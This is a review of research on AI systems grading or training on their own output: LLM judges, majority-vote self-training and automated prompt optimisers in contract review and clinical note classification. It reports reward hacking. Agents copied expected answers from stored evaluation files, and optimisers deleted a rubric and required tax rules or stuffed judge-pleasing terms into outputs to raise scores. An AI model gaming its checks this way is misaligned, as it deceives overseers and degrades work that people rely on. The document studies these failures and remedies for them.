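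Training had made the answers more plausible in general, and Llama and Gemma, which it had not targeted, responded to much the same signs of plausibility. After training, all three judges accepted 255 wrong answers that the panel would not have passed before, and 117 of these replaced answers that none of the judges had accepted. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

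### Committing to an answer before judging

When the judge was told to solve the problem itself before scoring, but could see the candidate's answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou's remedy turns that instruction into a procedure.

1. The judge receives the question. It may also see the candidate's answer.
2. Before making any comparison, it must write down a final answer of its own in a fixed form that a program can read.
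3. It accepts the candidate only if the two answers match.

When the judge committed to its own answer first, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2% on a set of 128 questions. Hiding the candidate's answer gave about the same result on the full test set, where the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers. The improvement therefore comes from the judge committing first, whether or not it can see the candidate's answer.

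The reason is simple. If the judge's answer really is independent, a wrong candidate can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake. Hence

f ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Zhou puts s at 0.93, so f should be at most 0.07. The judge that only had instructions to recompute was ten times over this limit, which means that it wasn't solving the problems independently.

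This remedy requires the judge to solve every problem, so checking an answer takes about as much work as writing one. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, none of about 380 wrong answers passed, but the writer's accuracy stayed flat.

It also depends on a judge that can do the task. In Zhou's maths experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the writer, without its usual reasoning, solved about 20%. A self-optimising agent normally writes as well as it can, so it has no such advantage when it judges. On the problems it got wrong, s may be close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Ability also made a difference in the programming experiment, where committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model judging its own programs.

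Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy on small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Each run had twelve rounds of eight candidates, and the best two seeded the next round. The score was half the pass rate on visible tests and half the judge's mark, while hidden tests measured correctness. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge's verdict quoted the faulty line as the reason for full marks.

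With commit-first judging, no faulty candidate scored that well in either run. On a second task, reading durations from text, commit-first judging raised the number of overrated candidates from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. In one of the commit-first runs, the candidates' correctness settled at 0.667, the same as that of the judge's solution.

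Success on the first task may also have been partly luck. When Gozel separately asked Opus 4.8 to solve it three times, only one solution was right. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and even with the ordinary prompt it overrated only 4 of 96 candidates. Gozel therefore recommends having a prospective judge attempt the tasks first, which cost about 15 pence for the larger model. The study covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the candidates' results and the hidden tests are public.

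Gozel also examined the default judging prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages. The remedy could apply to 24 of these prompts, but none of them uses it, and nine of the 24 include the advice to reason step by step, which failed in Zhou's experiment.

The remedy cannot be used for many tasks, because it requires answers that either match or don't. Two good application essays may have no sentences in common, and even an excellent summary written by the contract agent's judge would not show whether a different summary was accurate. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

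### Whether judges favour their own work

Researchers have also asked whether models show self-preference, which means grading their own work higher than work of the same quality from others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed the bias, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest.

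Models can favour their own work even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges yes-or-no questions that a program could also settle, such as whether a text contained commas or a piece of code passed a particular test. When work failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the work was their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do this when judging code, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. The bias varied widely between models, and a few showed none. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

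Part of this may not be favouritism. A model tends to get a question wrong because it finds the question hard, and it will then find the answers hard to judge, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two effects by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference

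P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time. After the correction, the figure was −7.6 points, meaning it slightly preferred other models' mistakes. For Gemma-2-9B on open-ended questions, the correction reduced the figure from 43.5% to 22.9 points. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across them. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

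Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when LLM judges were not told whose work they were marking (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). Labelling the work as the judge's own raised its marks, and labelling it as someone else's lowered them, whether or not the label was true.

When an agent chooses between two versions of its own work, a general bias towards that work is nearly harmless, since it raises both scores. The bias matters if the agent compares its work with an outsider's, or if a version only has to reach a fixed pass mark. The uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues measured is more of a problem, because the judge is least reliable on the questions the writer gets wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested 37 models as checkers, found that they often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. This error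 doesn't cancel out either, because it gives a version that reasons like the judge an advantage over a correct one that reasons differently.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The main argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a completed grid can be checked in a minute. If checking is also easier for language models, a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts could recognise the correct attempt and learn from it.

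The judge doesn't have to be very good for this to work. If the agent keeps only the answers it accepts, the share of correct answers among them is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f),

which is higher than a whenever the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Zhou's figures for the original 4-billion-parameter model give 28%, up from 21%, so its verdicts were worth something. After training, the same calculation gives 21% against an accuracy of 20%. Optimising against the judge had used up nearly all the information in its verdicts.

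The sudoku comparison assumes that an answer can be checked with simple rules, without solving the problem again. Maths answers often can't be checked this way. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain measured how well models pick from their own answers to 86 problems from AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are all whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%.

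In whole numbers, the model had a correct answer among its attempts on 47 problems and chose it on 36. Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible gain, which implies that an attempt picked at random would have been right on about 30 problems. Self-grading therefore got about six more problems right than random choice would have, and missed eleven. Choosing the most common answer, which other researchers use as a training reward, did not solve the selection problem.

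Jain also concludes that an outside checker helps only if it is at least as capable as the writer. A stronger model from another family raised the score by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3, but on 86 problems these are differences of three problems and two. The claim that the shortfall widens as models improve also needs more evidence, because it is based on just two model families.

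Small models do worse at grading their own answers. In *SIEVE*, Kim had six models of 2 to 31 billion parameters check their own GSM8K answers in a simple second pass, and none became more accurate. A pilot study, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, tested whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model could still recognise valid reasoning better than it could produce it on 51 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The model failed all the criteria the study had fixed in advance.

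How much self-checking helps also depends on the subject. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with the probability the model originally assigned to its answer, which takes less compute to obtain. For one 7-billion-parameter model, self-checking was better at separating right from wrong answers on school science questions, scoring 0.886 against 0.753 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On TruthfulQA, the original probability was clearly better.

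Self-grading has also produced gains. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated answers, filtered them with its own checks and trained on what remained, without correct answers to learn from. Its score rose by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 on HMMT, another competition. These figures are from the best of several settings, so they probably overstate the gain somewhat, but they come from a held-out check, and the model also improved on code and science. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), two models chose among their own answers by comparing them in pairs, which beat the other selection methods tested. Both methods stop filtering or selecting early, so neither result shows that the judge would stay reliable if the agent kept optimising against it.

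In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), Qwen3-8B solved hard maths problems, then criticised and revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds. The scores it gave its solutions rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The model took the limit to be the plain average of the starting numbers, answered 1,010, and accepted this answer when checking it. The right answer is 1,347, because later starting terms stay in the average for longer and so count for more. On another problem, the model rejected its wrong answer of 54 when checking it, recalculated, got 54 again and then accepted it.

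Wu and Raghunathan's remedy relies on the idea that mistakes are much easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. They showed the model reference solutions and had it criticise its own attempts, then trained a second copy to give the same criticisms without the references. On science problems that the original model had never solved in its initial trials, accuracy was 1.5% without any checking, 2.1% when revising with the untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained one. A model can therefore learn to check its own work, but in this case it learned from solutions that somebody else had supplied.

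In a further experiment without the reference solutions, Wu and Raghunathan took a writer that had stopped improving under ordinary training against an answer key and trained it further inside the loop. It criticised its own attempts and earned a reward only when its final answer matched the key. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, and its accuracy after 20 rounds of revision rose from 30.4% to 39.4%. The model could learn from its own criticism as long as that criticism served only as advice and the answer key supplied the score.

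## Training on agreement with one's own answers

A model can also produce its own reward by answering the same question many times. Training then rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. No judge reads the answers, so training can't make them more persuasive to one, but the score still comes entirely from the model. Some models trained this way do nearly as well as models trained on correct answers, but others end up giving the same answer to every question.

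### How voting rewards work

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a typical version. One step of training has four parts.

1. The model writes 32 answers to each question in a small batch.
2. A program reads the final answers and finds the most common one for each question. This is the majority answer, even if it has less than half the votes.
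3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. The next step uses the updated model.

The proxy score is the rate of agreement, and the true score is accuracy. The two are related because correct attempts at a maths problem all reach the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. The most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

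Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.50 and the right answer with probability 0.40, and each update multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e (about 2.718), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. After two updates, the wrong answer has risen from 0.50 to 0.73 to 0.88, while the right answer has fallen from 0.40 to 0.22 to 0.10. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the same two updates would raise the right answer to 0.88. The program makes the same calculation in both cases because it has no information about which answer is correct.

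If p₀ is the starting probability of the leading answer, then after k updates its probability pₖ satisfies

pₖ / (1 − pₖ) = eᵏ × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

The leading answer always ends up with a probability close to 1. This result assumes that the vote always picks the model's most probable answer and that training on one question doesn't affect any other. The first assumption is only roughly true. With 32 attempts, the right answer in the example would win the first vote about a quarter of the time by luck. After one update in favour of the wrong answer, the right answer's chance of winning drops below one in a thousand.

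Now suppose the right answer leads by 0.50 to 0.40 on 60% of questions and trails by the same margin on the rest. Average accuracy starts at 0.46, rises to 0.52, then 0.57, and levels off at 0.60. Agreement rises from 0.50 to nearly 1. Training has raised average accuracy, but the model is now almost always wrong on 40% of the questions.

In this simple picture, accuracy can't rise above that of the original majority vote, and it doesn't collapse. In real runs, accuracy has both risen above that level and collapsed, because the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one changes its answers to others.

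### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on 16 questions per step. They used three sets of questions: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME papers, and 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO collection. They measured held-out accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on AMC, another American competition. For comparison, they also trained the same model on correct answers.

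At its best, training on answers chosen by vote roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each training set. With MATH and the past AIME papers, it matched training on correct answers. With DAPO, it did as well at first, but accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the model's agreement with itself and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Training penalized that divergence, but with a weight of only 0.001.

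After 1,200 steps the model answered 1 to every question, surrounded by random text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it replied with the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1. The correct answer is 8. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

A model that answers 1 to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. A model that is always right earns the same reward, as does one that always repeats its original majority answers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn of the same shortcut with the answer 0 in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Shafayat and colleagues argue that we should expect training to find such a solution when it is easier to learn than the maths.

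The worked example suggests how this might begin. On a very hard question, the model's attempts give many different answers, so a default guess can win the vote with only a small share of the attempts. If the model answers 1 with probability 0.08 and every other answer is rarer, three updates raise that probability to 0.64. Training on other hard questions where 1 wins the vote shifts the shared weights in the same direction, so the model can start answering 1 on questions it could once solve.

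### Why wrong votes often do little damage

In other experiments, training on voting worked almost as well as training on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues trained three models both ways and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The scores were 51.0% for voting and 51.8% for correct answers on the first model, 67.8% and 67.4% on the second, and 78.2% for both on the third. These models improved by only two to four points, which left little room for a difference between the methods.

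*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a larger gain from a voting method called TTRL, which raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's single attempts were more accurate than its original majority vote, which the simple picture rules out.

Their explanation starts with how each training step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction across different questions. A hundred equal pushes in one direction have about ten times the combined strength of a hundred in unrelated directions, which mostly cancel.

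Wilson and colleagues split the update from voting into two parts:

voting update = (1 − β) × true update + sideways error,

where the true update is the one that correct answers would give. A positive β makes the step shorter, which mainly slows learning. The sideways error changes what the model learns. If R is its size relative to the true update, then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

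B is the number of questions, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The typical size of one question's contribution is s_g for the true updates and s_e for the sideways errors. The alignment between questions is ρ_g for the true updates and ρ_e for the errors, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction.

If 40% of the labels are wrong, all pushes are the same size and ρ_g is 0.02 (close to the measured value), errors that are unrelated to one another come to 26% of the true update with 256 questions and 9% with 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the true updates, they never fall below 40%, however large the batch.

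Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the update that voting would give and the update that correct answers would give, using the same set of answers for both. They then compared the directions of the two updates by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model, though the margin was nearly 0.08 for one Llama model.

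On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward. The first training batch contained 76 questions with a wrong majority answer. According to a linear estimate, the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

### Errors that point the same way

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Both versions reversed about the same number. The table gives the cosine with the true update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.

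| Rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random mistakes left the direction intact. With the length rule, 30% was enough to turn the update slightly away from the true one.

This also explains a weakness of confidence-based rewards, which favour answers the model assigns high probability. These rewards encourage a confident manner on every question, so their errors share a direction. One such reward, INTUITOR, had a cosine of 0.90 on the same model, or 0.97 after correcting for answer length. On two Llama models the corrected cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79. Larger batches can't remove these gaps.

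Majority voting would have the same weakness on questions that invite a common misconception. Wilson and colleagues predict it would fail there, but their experiments use only maths. A model that answers 1 to everything is an extreme case, since the same error appears on every question.

Their result also applies to single updates, and small differences can build up over a run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps of 256 questions, once with voting and once with correct answers. By step 20, voting had raised the accuracy of single attempts on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for correct answers. Majority-vote accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Voting had mostly taught the model to give its most common answer in a single attempt.

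The model also did some real learning. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training by voting, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as fresh samples from an unchanged model would correct by chance. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

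The voting run also showed early signs of drift. The gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 9 points to 15, but stayed at 9 to 10 in the run with correct answers. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues compared, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After step 15 the model's output became much more random, which they did not investigate. The collapsed model in the earlier experiment also produced near-random text, but 26 steps are too few to tell whether this run was heading toward collapse too.

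### What separates improvement from collapse

The four main runs by Shafayat and colleagues differ in difficulty, length and repetition. The step counts below are approximate and based on an assumed 16 questions per step.

| Training questions | Passes through the set | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all 17,398 | 1.1 | 1,200 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| DAPO, easiest third | 3 | 1,090 | No collapse |
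| MATH, 12,000 | More than 2 | More than 1,500 | Long improvement, then collapse |
| Past AIME papers, 919 | 10 | 570 | No collapse |

The two DAPO runs are the best comparison because they are about equally long. Training on the full set caused a collapse within the first pass, before any question was repeated, while training on the easiest third caused none in three passes. Difficulty therefore explains the collapse better than repetition does. The researchers successfully selected easy questions both by the original model's accuracy and by the size of its majority, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

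Training on the easy questions brought held-out accuracy to about the level reached by training with correct answers on all of DAPO. Training may have stayed stable partly because agreement quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little reward to gain. Shafayat and colleagues say that a longer run could still collapse.

A training run on a very small set of problems can stop improving before it collapses. A model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 settled on one answer to nearly every problem and then had nothing left to learn. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, found a similar limit with Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems. Agreement rose much faster than in training on correct answers, and accuracy stopped improving at around step 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling. Training on the majority vote raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Accuracy reached 23.5%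 when they also used the model's confidence to refine the votes and gave less weight to questions on which its answers had become too uniform.

The outcome also depends on what the model knows before this training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with very little data, wrong labels or rewards the models produced themselves. Qwen improved in maths and science under all three conditions, whereas Llama quickly reached its maximum training reward and learned little that carried over to new problems. Trained on eight correctly labelled maths problems, a small Qwen maths model took 302 steps to approach its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while a Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

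Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. Models were more likely to succeed if their written reasoning supported their final answers. Variety in the answers didn't predict success, since the Llama models had more of it. Training a Llama model on worked reasoning first let it improve under all three conditions, and further training on maths texts strengthened the effect.

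Whether the labels change with the model also matters. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and kept them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that answers 1 to everything is rewarded only where the original majority answer was 1, so this shortcut no longer works. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels gave much less of the true update than fresh ones, even though they were almost as accurate. A designer may therefore have to accept slower learning to get a score that the model can't change as it trains.

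Zhang and colleagues instead reward the reasoning, checking whether each stage already makes the final answer more probable than the alternatives. On MATH-500, their method scored 51.2% and 68.2% with the first two models, about the same as plain voting. By itself, this measure would still give the maximum reward to a model that answers 0 to everything, because there would be no alternative answers to compare. Zhang and colleagues add a separate reward for less predictable reasoning to keep the answers varied.

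The most direct protection is a small set of correct answers that are not used in the reward. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174 questions with known answers, was enough to determine when to stop training.

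## Prompt optimisers in contract review and clinical records

An agent that rewrites only its prompt can fail in much the same way as a model that trains on its own verdicts, and this has happened in everyday commercial use. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running prompt optimisers for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance checks and code review. Four of the reported failures began with a fault in the score. In a hospital study, the score came from clinicians' labels, which the optimiser could not influence, but repeated revision still made the prompts worse.

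### Two production loops

One of Wahi's loops improves agents that review contracts. A language model reads the cases an agent got wrong and rewrites the agent's prompt. The system then runs the agent again on a suite of test cases and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate is at least as high as before. There are ten suites, each with between 9 and 100 cases.

The grader depends on the suite. For seven compliance suites, human reviewers recorded whether each clause breaks the rules, which words are at fault and why. A program checks the agent's yes-or-no verdict and quoted words against these records, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent's explanation matches the reviewer's. For two larger contract suites, an LLM judge compares the agent's free-form output with a written statement of what it should contain.

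The other loop revises a judge, a language model that rates software repositories from 1 to 5. An optimiser rewrites the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference rating. The loop keeps the version with the lowest error.

### Four faults in the score

In an early prototype of the judge loop, the optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned free text without the expected ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. The human ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the prompt.

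Suppose people rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's mean error is 1.25. Rating every repository 3 gives a mean error of only 0.5, although it provides no information about any of them.

In the compliance work, the judge that compared explanations gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified faulty clauses no more precisely than before. This fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

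Some of those explanations may already have been sound. Wahi also describes a case where the judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The unchanged precision shows that the agent found faults no more reliably than before, but it doesn't show how many explanations deserved to pass.

In other early runs, agents could read the folders where the system stored results from previous evaluations. They opened a results file and returned the expected answer to the current case word for word. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite this way. After Wahi removed the agents' file tools and the old results, they passed 32 (68.1%). On five smaller suites, the agents also scored 100% with the files available, and between 35.3% and 88.9% without them.

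A badly written test case exposed the problem by requiring the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. The agents read the answer key without changing it, so this was reward hacking but not tampering. A score like this can't guide a prompt optimiser, because every version gets 100%. An acceptance test that allows ties would accept any edit, including a harmful one.

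The last failure began with a program that converted the reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant. It therefore wrongly labelled an agreement without legally required tax clauses "compliant", and the judge treated the agent's correct warning as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. A held-out check with labels from the same program could also have approved the change.

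### Trying to repair the judge

Wahi's code-quality judge was too lenient. It gave a service that leaked memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It also praised a library's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. Wahi ran six rounds on 54 repositories: a baseline, four rewrites of the judge's instructions and one change to the order of its output.

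| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for unclosed event subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 | 0.57 |

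The four rewrites achieved little. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and required the judge to write its explanation before its score. A language model produces text in sequence, so when the score comes first, the explanation can only justify a score the model has already given. Wahi argues more generally that a fixed output order constrains a judge even when it would ignore an instruction. Zhou's commit-first remedy for maths answers also relies on a fixed order.

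The evidence for the change of order is modest. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points, but measures it from round 5, which had the fewest matches. Round 6 gained three repositories over the baseline. Each result comes from a single run, and repeating an unchanged suite typically changed the result by up to one case.

The reference ratings are also weaker than they appear, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. Wahi then tuned a model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to rate the other 39. For those 39, the table therefore measures how well one model agrees with another.

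This makes another of Wahi's results hard to interpret. A judge prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched 80% of the ratings for those repositories, but only 51.9% across all 54. If those 15 are the ones the engineers rated, the prompt matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the switch from human to model ratings could explain some of it.

### Separate roles and mechanical checks

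Wahi concluded that no single component should both propose and apply a change. The resulting system, PROCTOR, divides each round among several components.

1. A Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, without suggesting new wording.
2. An Optimizer drafts a small edit, which it can neither test nor apply.
3. Mechanical checks limit the edit to one new example and, in most cases, two changed instructions. They also reject any text that tells the agent to open files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still asks for the same output format.
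4. A Teacher, which is another language model, grades the text of the edit, including whether a new rule is likely to generalise.
5. An Orchestrator, the only component with access to tools, applies the edit and reruns the cases. If the pass rate falls, the system tries to repair the edit and restores the old prompt if it can't.

Let M(p) be 1 if edit p passes the mechanical checks, T(p) be 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R be the pass rate on the training cases. An edit to prompt S survives only if

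M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S + p) ≥ R(S).

The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The agents under test now run without access to old results. Wahi also plants an impossible case, called a canary, in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An exploit could still go unnoticed by this check if it failed the canary and passed every other case.

These measures address the deleted rubric and the answer key. The other two failures, a preamble of favoured terms and the deletion of the tax rules, are harder to stop. Both raise the pass rate, and both could pass the mechanical checks, which would leave only the Teacher to stop them.

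The Teacher is an LLM judge too, and its record is mixed. Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds. Six were edits that the Teacher approved but that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three others told the agent to read files or run commands. Two contained too many examples, because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three and the mechanical check allowed one.

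The last two entries are the deleted rubric and the answer key. Wahi counts all 13 as bad changes that the automatic checks prevented. This overstates what the checks achieved because, according to the same report, the loop had adopted the prompt with the deleted rubric and only a human audit caught it.

After a rejection, the Optimizer can revise its edit up to three times, with the Teacher's earlier objections in its context. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. But some of the Teacher's work is hard to automate. For example, a limit on contract length is a sound rule if it comes from a professional standard, but overfitting if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. A program can't tell which it is by reading the prompt, because the wording may be identical.

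PROCTOR sets aside held-out cases only for suites of at least 20 cases, so the seven compliance suites have none. On the 100-case suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats the similar gains as evidence of real generalisation, but the held-out gain is only two cases. The same kind of judge marked both groups, so wording that merely appealed to the judge could have raised both figures.

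In that run, diagnosing, writing and grading the edit took about 15,000 tokens (short units of text), while running the tests took about 45 million. The mechanical checks added almost nothing by comparison.

Wahi is the sole author of this report, and outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the systems are proprietary. All the agents and judges came from one model family. The exact percentages deserve little weight, and the report can't show how common each failure is. The mechanisms are more convincing because each follows from the loop's structure.

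### A symptom found in 3% of records

A prompt optimiser can fail even with accurate labels if it has too few of them. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' labels on 400 medical notes, half for development and half for validation. The task was to decide whether a note recorded a given symptom. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of notes, chest pain in 12% and brain fog from long Covid in 3%.

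Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both classified the notes and rewrote the prompt. The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom. Each of the seven rounds measured sensitivity, the share of positive notes that the classifier found, and specificity, the share of negative notes that it correctly left unmarked. If either was below its target, the model explained the relevant errors and rewrote the prompt to correct them.

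The loop also used a combined score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of positive notes found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positive notes missed. If F1 on the development notes fell from one round to the next, the loop went back to the previous prompt and tried a different revision.

In rounds 3 and 6, the brain-fog classifier missed every positive validation note, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%. The published scores imply that only six of the 200 validation notes were positive, so a classifier that always answers "no" would be right on 194 notes, or 97%. At 95% accuracy, the brain-fog classifier missed all six and also labelled four negative notes positive.

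The optimisation loop described in the paper worked towards targets for sensitivity and specificity and compared prompts by F1, which is zero when a classifier finds none of the positive notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's account for general readers, implies that the loop was optimising for accuracy, which the paper's methods don't support. High accuracy could still mislead a person reading the results.

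Sensitivity swung between 0 and 1 because successive revisions corrected in opposite directions. One revision tightened the definition of brain fog, which removed false alarms but also excluded real cases, and the next broadened it again. The validation set had six positive notes, so each one accounted for 17 percentage points of sensitivity, and a single change of wording could affect several notes at once.

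Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. A guiding agent stepped in when a round brought no improvement and told the optimiser to try another direction. A selector chose the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes after all seven rounds had finished. The table gives F1 scores, on the validation notes except in the last column.

| Symptom | Round 1 | Round 7 | Best round | With guiding agent | With guiding agent, development notes |
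|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

All three classifiers ended worse than they began. Cagan and colleagues say the decline was more severe for rarer symptoms, which is true of the swings in sensitivity but not of F1. F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain, the rarer of the two.

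For brain fog, the guiding agent produced the highest development score and a validation score of zero. Cagan and colleagues explain that active guidance gave the system more ways to fit the development notes. With so few positive notes, a prompt can score well by matching details that don't recur elsewhere. For the other two symptoms, the guiding agent did better than an unguided seventh round. According to the hospital's account, guidance intensified the swings, but the paper reports smaller swings on the development notes.

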